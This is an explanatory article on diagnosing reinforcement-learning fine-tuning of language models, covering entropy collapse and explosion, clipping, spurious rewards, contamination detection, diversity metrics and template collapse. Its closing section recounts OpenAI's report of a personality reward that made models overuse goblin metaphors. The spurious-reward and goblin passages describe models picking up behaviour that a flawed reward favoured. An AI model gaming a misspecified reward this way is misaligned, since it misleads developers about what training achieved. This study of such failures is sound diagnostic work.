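The sampled-token estimate averages $-\log p$ over the tokens the model wrote. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) defines entropy as the expected value of $-\log p$, so the estimate is right on average, but it is noisy. At the position with an entropy of 0.17, the estimate is 0.03 when the model writes its most likely token and 4.61 when it writes another, so the standard deviation is 0.78. The standard error is about a fifth of the true value over 500 independent positions like this, and about 1.5% over 100,000. The estimate also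 requires sampling from the same distribution that supplies the probabilities. At temperature 0 the model always writes its most likely token, so the estimate at this position would be 0.03 every time.

A top-$k$ estimate leaves out the less likely tokens. Keeping only the two most likely tokens in the first example, and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, gives 0.38 nats instead of 0.94. With $k=20$ the error is usually much smaller for a confident model, but a rescaled estimate can never exceed $\log 20$, or 3.0 nats, however random the model becomes. The problem is worse without rescaling. If GPT-2 gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability, 20 of them would contribute only 0.004 nats, so a model producing pure noise would seem to have collapsed. Logging the total probability of the top $k$ tokens shows when the estimate is missing too much of the distribution.

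The average also depends on how much of the text is predictable. If an answer has $n_1$ tokens with average entropy $h_1$, their entropies add up to $n_1h_1$. Adding $n_2$ tokens with average entropy $h_2$ raises the total to $n_1h_1+n_2h_2$, so the new average is

$$\bar H = \frac{n_1h_1+n_2h_2}{n_1+n_2}.$$

Suppose a model writes 400 tokens with an average entropy of 0.60 nats per token, then starts adding 200 tokens of filler at 0.05. The overall average falls to 0.42, a drop of 31%, even though the entropy of the original 400 tokens hasn't changed. A masked end token can produce this kind of filler. Averaging over only the first 200 tokens of each answer removes the effect if the filler comes at the end, but not if it is spread throughout the answer.

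### Why rewarding winners concentrates probability

In the earlier example, the tokens at one position had probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the model reaches a right answer 80% of the time after the most likely token and 40% of the time after any other, its overall success rate is 68%. The most likely token therefore has an advantage of $0.80-0.68=0.12$, and each of the others has an advantage of $0.40-0.68=-0.28$.

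On average, a policy-gradient step changes each token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, by the learning rate times the token's probability times its advantage. With a learning rate of 1, which is unrealistically high but makes the change visible, the favourite's logit rises by 0.084 and each of the other logits falls by 0.028. Entropy drops from 0.94 to 0.89 as the favourite's probability rises from 0.70 to 0.72, and the next step raises it further.

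If the success rates were the other way round, the favourite would drop to 0.68 and the entropy would rise to 0.99. So reward lowers entropy only when it agrees with what the model already prefers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived the general rule. Raising the logit of token $a$ changes the entropy at a rate of $-\pi(a)(\log\pi(a)+H)$. Multiplying this by the logit change and summing over tokens gives

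$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A(a)$ is the token's advantage and the covariance is taken over tokens drawn from the model. They found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which is why entropy kept falling. This makes sense for a pretrained model, whose favourite tokens are usually a decent guide to what works.

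Hao and colleagues sort the possible updates into four kinds.

| | Token the model considers likely | Token the model considers unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| In an answer with a positive advantage | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| In an answer with a negative advantage | entropy rises | entropy falls |

In their formula, a token counts as likely if its probability exceeds $e^{-H}$, which is 0.39 in the first example and 0.85 in the second. Since the model mostly samples likely tokens, most cases fall in the left-hand column. Accordingly, entropy collapsed quickly when the team trained only on right answers and stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones.

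The formulas explain the direction of change better than its size. Cui and colleagues report that their covariance term matched the measured changes exactly. But when Hao and colleagues tested that estimate in three training runs, its correlation with the real changes ranged from roughly 0 to 0.05. They attribute the weak correlation to the assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their own estimate had correlations of 0.39 to 0.42, which still leaves over 80% of the variance unexplained.

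By the same reasoning, flipping the sign of the reward in a maths run would penalise the tokens that a competent model favours. Entropy should therefore rise at first, then fall as the model settles on wrong answers. If entropy normally declines under a given recipe, an early rise is a good reason to check the sign.

As entropy falls, the model's answers to each prompt become more alike. Once they all earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Verma treats this loss of variation in rewards and entropy collapse as two measures of the same failure. The share of prompts whose answers all earn the same reward, which TRL logs, is therefore a useful check on the entropy curve.

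### Clipping, repeated updates and narrow data

The clip in GRPO normally stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%. A token at 0.50 can therefore gain 0.10 in one round of updates, while a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) calls this upper-clipping bias. The limit mainly holds back unlikely tokens in good answers, which would otherwise have raised entropy. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 28%, a change known as Clip-Higher.

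Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, varied both limits while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model.

| Maximum fall | Maximum rise | What entropy did |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | collapsed |
| 20% | 28% | rose during training |
| 28% | 20% | collapsed furthest |
| 12% | 20% | fell less than with 20% and 20% |
| no limit | no limit | second highest of the five |

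Loosening the lower limit has the opposite effect to loosening the upper one. It lets training push unlikely tokens in bad answers down further, which concentrates probability on the remaining tokens.

A rounding error can distort the limits without anyone changing a setting. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, before computing the ratio between the new and old probabilities. They prove that this biases the ratio upwards, and measured tokens hitting the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often. The effect is like loosening the lower limit and tightening the upper one, the combination that lowers entropy most. Computing the ratio in full precision fixes it. A team could detect this fault from entropy, but would need a healthy run of the same recipe to see that the decline was too steep.

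Repeated updates on old samples speed up the rise or fall of entropy. Jin and colleagues made one, two or four updates on each batch. More updates made entropy fall faster with the default limits and rise faster with Clip-Higher. They also raised the training reward, but average accuracy on the maths tests improved by less than 1 point, and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell.

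Narrow training data also lowers entropy. Subsets chosen by clustering to be less varied left the model with lower entropy than random subsets of the same size, at every size except 5,031 samples. Smaller subsets generally lowered entropy further. Yet a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on about 17,000. An unusually low entropy curve may therefore mean that someone loaded only part of the dataset, but it doesn't show that the model performs worse.

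### Does falling entropy pay for accuracy?

Cui and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the relation between entropy and test score $R$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and data. As entropy falls towards zero, the score rises towards a ceiling of $b-a$, so on this account the model gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when no entropy is left.

They tested 11 models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. This roughly matches the formula, which implies that a model starting at 0.6 nats makes 79% of its possible gain by the time it has lost 73% of its entropy, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. A fit to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1 point.

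The formula describes runs with no intervention to preserve entropy, and the team's own remedies outperformed those runs. One of them, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's instructions for reproducing the work with the verl training library, entropy under KL-Cov was over ten times higher than in the ordinary run once the ordinary run's entropy had levelled off. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2 on seven maths benchmarks with KL-Cov and 45.8 without it. For a 7-billion-parameter model the gap was only 2 points, and Clip-Higher barely changed that model's average.

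Jin and colleagues also raised accuracy without a lasting fall in entropy, by adding a bonus that acted only when entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus. They found no consistent relation between entropy and accuracy across benchmarks. If accuracy always rose as entropy fell, the rank correlation between them would be −1. It was −0.89 on a coding test, between −0.15 and 0.42 on five maths tests, and 0.63 on a test of following instructions.

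Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy over the course of training matters more than its final value. In their experiments, runs with low entropy throughout training scored worse, while runs whose entropy differed only in the last steps scored about the same. If this holds generally, a steep fall in entropy early in training deserves more attention than the same fall near the end.

### A search agent whose entropy collapsed

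Verma logged several versions of a search agent, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that answers questions by querying a search tool. The record comes from one practitioner and covers few runs, and the published curves are interpolated between logged points.

In the first version, entropy fell 63%, from 0.188 to 0.070, over 250 steps. The answers to each prompt converged, differences in reward disappeared, and learning stalled. The run didn't crash, and the reward could still have seemed flat but acceptable.

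Verma added a bonus for high entropy in the next two versions. A small bonus failed to stop the collapse, and a large one made the output incoherent. He concluded that no constant bonus would work, because the downward pressure on entropy changes during training. Jin and colleagues' adaptive bonus avoids this problem by adjusting its strength as entropy changes. Verma's fourth version used Clip-Higher, and its entropy stayed healthy for a few hundred steps before collapsing.

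The fifth version added Clip-Cov, another remedy from Cui and colleagues, which leaves a tiny share of high-covariance tokens out of the update. Entropy swung up and down by decreasing amounts. Verma first recorded an equilibrium of 0.73, but by step 750 entropy was drifting towards 0.64. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one set of factual questions and by 5.6 on another, so the slow decline did no visible harm on those questions.

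A fixed alarm threshold transfers poorly between runs. The default threshold of 1.0 in rlwatch would have flagged both the first and fifth versions. The lower setting of 0.5 would not have flagged the fifth version at its recorded levels, but it would have flagged the first even if entropy had stayed at 0.188.

### When entropy explodes

An entropy explosion is a rise in entropy so large that randomness in the model's answers overwhelms the reward signal. An oversized entropy bonus can cause it, as in Verma's runs. So can a loose upper clipping limit, especially with several updates per batch, or a reward that mostly penalises.

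Penalties raise entropy because they don't indicate a better choice. When training lowers the logit of a likely token, the lost probability goes to all the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, including tokens that make no sense in context. Rewarding a particular alternative would shift the probability to it.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, tracked token entropy in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model trained with DAPO. Clip-Higher prevented entropy from collapsing, but entropy surged between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it remained high and unstable while accuracy levelled off. Answers with negative advantages accounted for most of the increase in entropy.

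They blame comparing each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose one of eight answers to a hard problem is right. Under GRPO it gets an advantage of 2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.38, even if some of them contain mostly sound reasoning. They instead replace the average with a quantile of the rewards, so the model learns only from its rare right answers on hard problems and only from its remaining mistakes on easy ones. In their experiments, this kept entropy steadier and improved single-attempt accuracy.

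Despite the surge, the model did better with Clip-Higher. It scored 40.6% on AIME 2024 with the upper limit at 26%, compared with 32.3% at 20%. A team that reacted to the rising entropy by going back to the 20% limit would probably have made the model worse.

High entropy also doesn't guarantee variety. Wu and colleagues looked at which words the model wrote where it was most uncertain. Early in training these included "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80 formulaic words such as "so" and "let" dominated. Average entropy can likewise stay high in template collapse, where answers differ from one another but no longer depend on the prompt.

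Average entropy may rise only slightly during an explosion that ruins long answers. Suppose the chance of an out-of-place token rises from 0.01% to 0.1% at each position. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one such token rises from 10% to 63%. But if the probability of out-of-place tokens is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, average entropy rises by less than 0.02 nats. Stray words or characters in the text would be easier to notice. Another sign is a widening gap between accuracy at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and accuracy at the normal sampling temperature. The truncation rate may also rise if the end token loses probability along with the model's other likely choices.

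### Random and wrong rewards

If faulty reward code scores answers at random or compares them with the wrong solutions, the model's accuracy may still rise. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several deliberately bad rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems. It found that accuracy could rise almost as much as with a correct reward.

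| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Matching a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random, regardless of the answer | 21.4 |
| Using the required answer format | 13.8 |

The results don't generalise well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checkers, reports that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards. Even the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

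Researchers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to the clipping bias described above, which can strengthen habits that the model learned in pretraining even when the reward carries no information. One such habit in this Qwen model was reasoning by writing code.

Others think the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a third view, that the clipping bias is too weak to teach anything and the outcome depends on how strong the model was to begin with. It treats the question as open because the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

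The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several such papers, including this one, should have compared their trained models with the original model under better prompting. A later post by Shao's team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, supports this. The team found that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training on random rewards did. Much of the apparent learning may therefore have just made up for a poor default prompt.

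Entropy is unlikely to reveal a random reward. Because the reward doesn't depend on the answer, each token's expected advantage is zero, and the covariance formula predicts no steady change in entropy in either direction. If clipping then favours the tokens that were already likely, entropy should drift down, as it does in a healthy run. A falling curve therefore doesn't prove that the reward is correct. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* used low entropy as the reward, without reference answers, and reports better reasoning.

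The reward curve is more informative here. If the code awards a point at random half the time, the average reward stays near 50% throughout the run, however much the test score improves. Wrong solutions are harder to detect from the reward curve, because the model can learn to match them. The most direct check for either fault is to take about 100 scored answers and see whether the right ones received higher rewards. To find out whether the model has improved, the team should test it on problems published after its pretraining data was collected.

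### Test questions that leak into training

Test questions can also leak into the training data for reinforcement learning. The model's test score then overstates its ability, while loss and reward look normal. Most leak detectors check for the unusually high probability that a model assigns to text it memorised in supervised training. In reinforcement learning the model never has to imitate a reference answer, so this signal is mostly absent.

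In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of contamination in entropy instead. They mixed half the problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 into a training set of about 46,000 maths problems and kept the other half out. They ran similar tests with artificial logic puzzles, which the models couldn't have seen in pretraining.

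Entropy collapsed more on the leaked questions, since training had repeatedly rewarded one way of solving them. But it collapsed on many clean questions too, and the team judged entropy unreliable as a detector when used directly. Jin and colleagues found that training on maths lowered entropy more on maths prompts than on prompts from other subjects, so a low value may only mean that the question resembles the training data.

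Tao and colleagues therefore added a second step. The model answers a question at temperature 0, then sees its own answer and has to solve the problem in a different way. If it has memorised one solution path, it tends to repeat it. The program records the entropy at every token of both answers as two sequences, $E_1$ and $E_2$, and computes

$$\text{score}=\cos(E_1,E_2)\times\frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)}.$$

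The cosine measures how similar the two sequences are once the shorter one is padded with zeros. The second factor lowers the score when the answers differ in length. A high score suggests that the question was in the training data. The method improved AUC by up to 30% over earlier detectors, most of which performed close to chance.

The AIME results deserve some caution because each year has only 30 problems, 15 leaked and 15 clean. With so few, the AUC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.11, so an AUC of 0.7 on one year could be luck. The method is mainly useful to outsiders who can't see the training data. A team with its own dataset can search it for the test questions, which takes less work and gives a clearer answer, though a simple search may miss reworded questions.

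### Telling healthy decline from collapse

Simple entropy thresholds don't work as warning signs, because successful runs also lose most of their entropy. Cui and colleagues' models lost 73% of their entropy while making most of their gains, so an alarm set at a 50% fall would have gone off in a typical run. As with output length, earlier good runs of the same recipe make a better baseline. The team can then check whether the model has lost anything useful.

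One useful check is pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 problems before training, and afterwards always solves 30 of them and never solves the other 70. Its single-attempt accuracy has risen from 20% to 30%, but its pass@64 has fallen from nearly 100% to 30%. The trained model is better for users who see one answer, but it is a worse starting point for more training because it can no longer learn from occasional correct answers to the other 70 problems.

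Another check is whether the model is still more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Jin and colleagues compared the average log probability per token in right and wrong answers. Before training, the Qwen model gave clearly higher probabilities to right answers. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap. Deliberately lowering entropy narrowed it further, while a bonus for higher entropy reduced the narrowing. If the model is becoming as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, it is harder to argue that a fall in entropy reflects learning.

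Low entropy is desirable for some tasks, such as filling in forms or converting dates, where the model should be nearly certain of every token. Verma also reports GSPO runs in which low entropy accompanied productive learning, and he advises reading entropy together with validation results.

Supervised fine-tuning also lowers entropy, because the model fits its training examples more and more closely. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, counteracted this by choosing correct worked solutions to which the model assigned low probability. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 26.2% with these examples, 20.2% with randomly chosen ones and 18.1% with high-probability ones. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on low-probability solutions still scored higher than the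 one trained on random solutions, at 28.4% against 22.7%. Since the choice of supervised examples can change a model's entropy before reinforcement learning begins, a team that changes those examples needs a new entropy baseline even if the rest of the training process stays the same.

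## Vocabulary and variety across answers

Token entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, is calculated one position at a time, without comparing answers. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to end every 400-token answer with the same five-token sign-off. Average entropy would barely change, but counting repeated phrases across answers would reveal the sign-off.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also distinguishes variety in a model's token predictions from variety in its finished outputs. It finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect these two kinds of variety differently, so a team can't infer one from the other.

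### Four measures on six short answers

Suppose two models each answer the question "How can I relax this evening?" three times.

| Model A | Model B |
|---|---|
| Try a walk in the park. | Walk home slowly after work today. |
| Try a swim in the lake. | Today, walk slowly home from work. |
| Try a nap in the shade. | When work ends, slowly stroll home. |

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. (Here, "token" means each occurrence of a word, not a language model's token.) None of these answers repeats a word, so each has a ratio of 1. Averaging the ratios of individual answers can't detect repetition between them.

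Distinct-n pools the answers and divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number. With n = 1, it is the type-token ratio of the pooled text. Both models use 10 different words out of 18, so both score 0.56. Model A repeats the word pairs "try a" and "in the", which leaves 11 different pairs out of 15, while all 15 of model B's pairs are different.

Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts:

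$$\text{BLEU}=B\,(p_1p_2\cdots p_N)^{1/N}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the text's n-word sequences that occur in the references, and $B$ is a penalty for texts shorter than the references. Self-BLEU scores each answer against the model's other answers and averages the results, so a high value means little variety. In each of model A's answers, four of the six words and two of the five word pairs also occur in the other answers, which gives $\sqrt{4/6\times 2/5}=0.52$ for $N=2$. Model B never repeats a pair and scores 0. The usual setting is $N=4$, which would give 0 for both models because neither repeats a three-word sequence.

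The compression ratio is the size of the pooled text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. These programs replace each repeat of an earlier string with a short pointer, so repetitive text has a higher ratio. Real compressors also add a fixed overhead that would be too large relative to six short sentences, so the table uses a toy version that replaces repeated strings of four or more characters with a pointer counted as three characters.

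| Measure | Model A | Model B | More variety means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio within answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | higher |
| Distinct-1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | higher |
| Distinct-2 | 0.73 | 1.00 | higher |
| Self-BLEU, N = 2 | 0.52 | 0.00 | lower |
| Compression ratio | 1.34 | 1.24 | lower |

Model B scores as more varied on every measure that separates the two models, even though it made one suggestion three times and model A made three different suggestions. A program has to compare meanings to detect this. The usual method is to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the distance between pairs of embeddings.

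*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions one project that put self-BLEU and an embedding measure into the reward to get more varied test prompts. A team that does this can no longer use those measures as an independent check.

### Longer answers look more repetitive

All four word-based measures depend on the amount of text. Suppose a model draws every word at random from 1,000 equally likely words. In 1,000 words of output it will use about 632 different ones, a distinct-1 of 0.63. In 2,000 words it will use about 865, a distinct-1 of 0.43. Distinct-1 falls because fewer unused words remain, even though the model draws words in the same way. Self-BLEU rises with the length of the answers, because longer answers contain more sequences that can match, and with the number of answers compared. Compression ratios rise because the compression program has more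 earlier text to point back to.

A fault that only lengthens answers can look like a loss of variety. The simplest remedy is to cut every answer to the same length, say 100 words, and use the same number of answers per prompt at each checkpoint. Prompts with answers shorter than that at either checkpoint have to be dropped from both. The comparison then covers only the openings of answers, which tend to be more formulaic than the rest, so later changes have to be checked separately.

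Some researchers correct for length instead. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, or EAD:

$$\text{EAD}_n=\frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}.$$

$U$ is the number of different n-word sequences, $T$ is the total number of sequences, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The denominator is the number of different sequences that $T$ random draws from $V$ equally likely ones would produce on average. In the example above, EAD is 1 at both lengths.

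The correction is much weaker in practice, because the study sets $V$ to the size of the model's whole token vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 4,000 in the output, the formula gives an expected count of 3,921 distinct tokens, so the correction changes plain distinct-1 by only 2%. Real text repeats common words much sooner than the formula implies, so cutting answers to equal length is safer.

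### Where training loses variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early study. It compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model, with supervised fine-tuning and with picking the best of several samples. RLHF models handled unfamiliar prompts better than supervised ones but gave less varied outputs. According to Karouzos and colleagues, variety fell both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts.

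In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) extended that comparison to four preference-training methods, with 16 answers per prompt. Their overall diversity score averages an embedding measure, a measure of whether answers imply one another, and EAD. The methods had similar overall scores but differed on the embedding measure. As the two imaginary models show, variety of wording and variety of meaning can move in opposite directions, and averaging them can hide both changes.

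Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters whose developers published intermediate checkpoints. They compared 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, from summarising to story writing. Each checkpoint wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and most tasks had up to 500 prompts.

The checkpoints come from three lines of training that share a base model. The Think line began with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models. The Instruct line started from the Think line's supervised checkpoint and trained on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources. Both lines then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning. The third line, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement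 learning directly to the base model.

The table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning, measured by embeddings, was left after each stage.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

Imitating two teachers removed most of the variety in the Think line before any preference training began. The Instruct line started from that narrowed checkpoint, and training on broader data raised its variety from 38% to 62%. DPO then removed most of that gain. So reinforcement learning isn't always the cause of lost variety, although the Instruct line's different starting point makes it hard to isolate the effect of the data.

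EAD, the word measure, moved the opposite way on creative writing. It rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the embedding measure fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model told much more similar stories in much more varied words. Part of the rise in EAD may reflect length or looping text in the base model's output. The study's length analysis can't rule this out because it averages over all 13 models. On grade-school maths, EAD fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

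As far as anyone knows, none of these models was corrupted. A model can evidently lose 62% of its variety of meaning in one stage of a sound training run, and an automated judge preferred the final Think model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time. Using lost variety as a warning sign therefore requires a baseline from the same stage of an earlier run, as with length and entropy.

Some of the lost variety was not useful. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the base model was right only 18% of the time, and much of its variety came from incorrect programs. When the researchers looked only at correct programs, less than 10% of the loss remained. The same restriction left over 80% of the loss on a test of following formatting instructions. Where a checker is available, measuring variety only among correct answers shows much more clearly how much useful variety was lost.

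A loss of variety among correct answers also makes majority voting less useful. On grade-school maths, a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical.

The study also tested the Think models with their written reasoning switched off and concluded that this doesn't restore variety, but its results for summaries of Reddit posts contradict that conclusion. For those summaries, the embedding measure doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, while EAD fell from 0.78 to 0.56. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the extra variety was probably error. Because the reasoning setting can change these measures, a team has to keep it fixed when comparing checkpoints.

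### Varied answers that ignore the prompt

Measures of variety for a single prompt all miss template collapse, in which answers vary between samples but no longer depend on the prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found it in agents trained by reinforcement learning on puzzles, maths, web shopping and other tasks. Let $X$ be everything the agent has seen so far and $Z$ the reasoning it writes before it acts. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

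$$H(Z)=H(Z\mid X)+I(X;Z).$$

$H(Z\mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning $Z$ varies when the prompt $X$ is fixed. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much information the reasoning carries about the prompt.

Suppose there are four equally likely prompts. One model picks one of four stock texts at random, whatever the prompt, so its $H(Z\mid X)$ is $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats, and its mutual information is zero. Another model always writes the same text for a given prompt, but a different text for each prompt, so its $H(Z\mid X)$ is zero and its mutual information is 1.39 nats. The total is 1.39 nats for both models, so counting words across the whole panel wouldn't separate them. The useless first model would look healthier by token entropy, which tracks only $H(Z\mid X)$.

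Computing mutual information exactly would require summing over every possible text, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by checking whether the model can match each piece of reasoning to its prompt. They take $P$ prompts with $G$ samples each and compute $L_{i,k,j}$, the log probability the model gives to sample $k$ from prompt $i$ when given prompt $j$.

The easiest version to interpret is retrieval accuracy, the share of samples that are most probable under their own prompt. If reasoning ignores the prompt, accuracy falls to chance, or $1/P$. With 64 prompts, that is 1.6%. A continuous version compares the probability under the true prompt with the average over all prompts:

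$$\hat I=\frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|}\left(L_{i,k,i}-\log\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j}e^{L_{i,k,j}}\right),$$

where $|Z_{i,k}|$ is the number of tokens in the sample. This needs no second model, but every sample has to be scored under every prompt. Eight prompts with 16 samples each require 1,024 scores.

The continuous version has its own length problem. The term in brackets can never exceed $\log P$, so the estimate for a sample of 500 tokens and 8 prompts is at most about 0.004 nats per token, and doubling the length of the reasoning halves that ceiling. Retrieval accuracy doesn't have this ceiling, so it is the better choice when length changes during a run.

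Across runs with different training settings, the best mutual-information measure, a version of $\hat I$ rescaled by its spread within the batch, had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information tracked task success more closely, but +0.39 leaves most of the difference between runs unexplained. The comparison includes runs that used a remedy the team designed to raise mutual information, which may make the correlation look stronger than it would be in ordinary runs.

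In the training run that Wang and colleagues plot, retrieval accuracy fell well before task success did. Entropy spiked in that run, although they call template collapse invisible to entropy. An alarm for unusually high entropy might therefore have gone off, though one for low entropy would not have. Reasoning also became shorter in all eight settings they examined, but one of these used their remedy, so a fall in length doesn't prove template collapse.

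They trace the problem to prompts on which every attempt earns nearly the same reward, so that only the KL penalty and any entropy bonus still act with full strength. Neither term encourages the model to respond to the prompt. They therefore skip the prompts whose rewards vary least, which raised average success on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. TRL's log of prompts with identical rewards is therefore useful here too.

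### The goblins in ChatGPT

A reward can also make a model use certain words more often while hardly affecting the overall variety of its output. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how several OpenAI models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. They counted "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had already noticed a few of each and asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but even these increases didn't seem especially alarming.

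Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked again. This time it found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an option that told the model to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

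To find out what had taught the model to do this, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. That figure is a share of datasets, not answers, and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

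The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which answers written during reinforcement learning went into later supervised training data, so the next model learned the habit by imitation. The data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

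OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often again even though it never had the Nerdy option. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning creatures.

The post contrasts this with bugs that show up in a failing test or a spiking metric. Length, refusal rate and token entropy would not have revealed it, because swapping one metaphor for another adds a few tokens at most, doesn't affect refusals, and changes entropy at only a handful of positions. Distinct-n probably wouldn't have revealed it either, since one favourite word among thousands barely changes the total.

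### What it takes to find a word nobody has named

A team can count every word instead of waiting for someone to notice one. How many answers it needs to sample depends on how rare the word is. OpenAI's post doesn't give the original rate at which ChatGPT mentioned goblins, but if it were, for example, 0.1% of answers, a 175% rise would bring it to 0.275%.

Detecting this rise takes about 18,000 answers from each model if the word is named in advance, using the sample-size formula for refusal rates with the same 1% error rate and 90% power. Screening 50,000 words takes about 51,000 answers per model, because the Bonferroni correction cuts the error rate for each test to 0.00002%. Screening ten million two-word phrases as well, to catch tics such as a new sign-off, would take about 67,000. These broader searches therefore need only three or four times as many answers as a test of one word.

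A prompt panel is far too small to detect a change in how often a rare word appears. With 1,110 prompts, the expected number of answers containing "goblin" would go from about one to about three. Reinforcement learning produces enough text without extra sampling, since 100 steps with 512 rollouts each yield 51,200 answers. But answers to the same prompt tend to share words, so more answers are needed than if they were independent. The metric should count answers that contain the word rather than total uses, because a single story about goblins could contain it 50 times.

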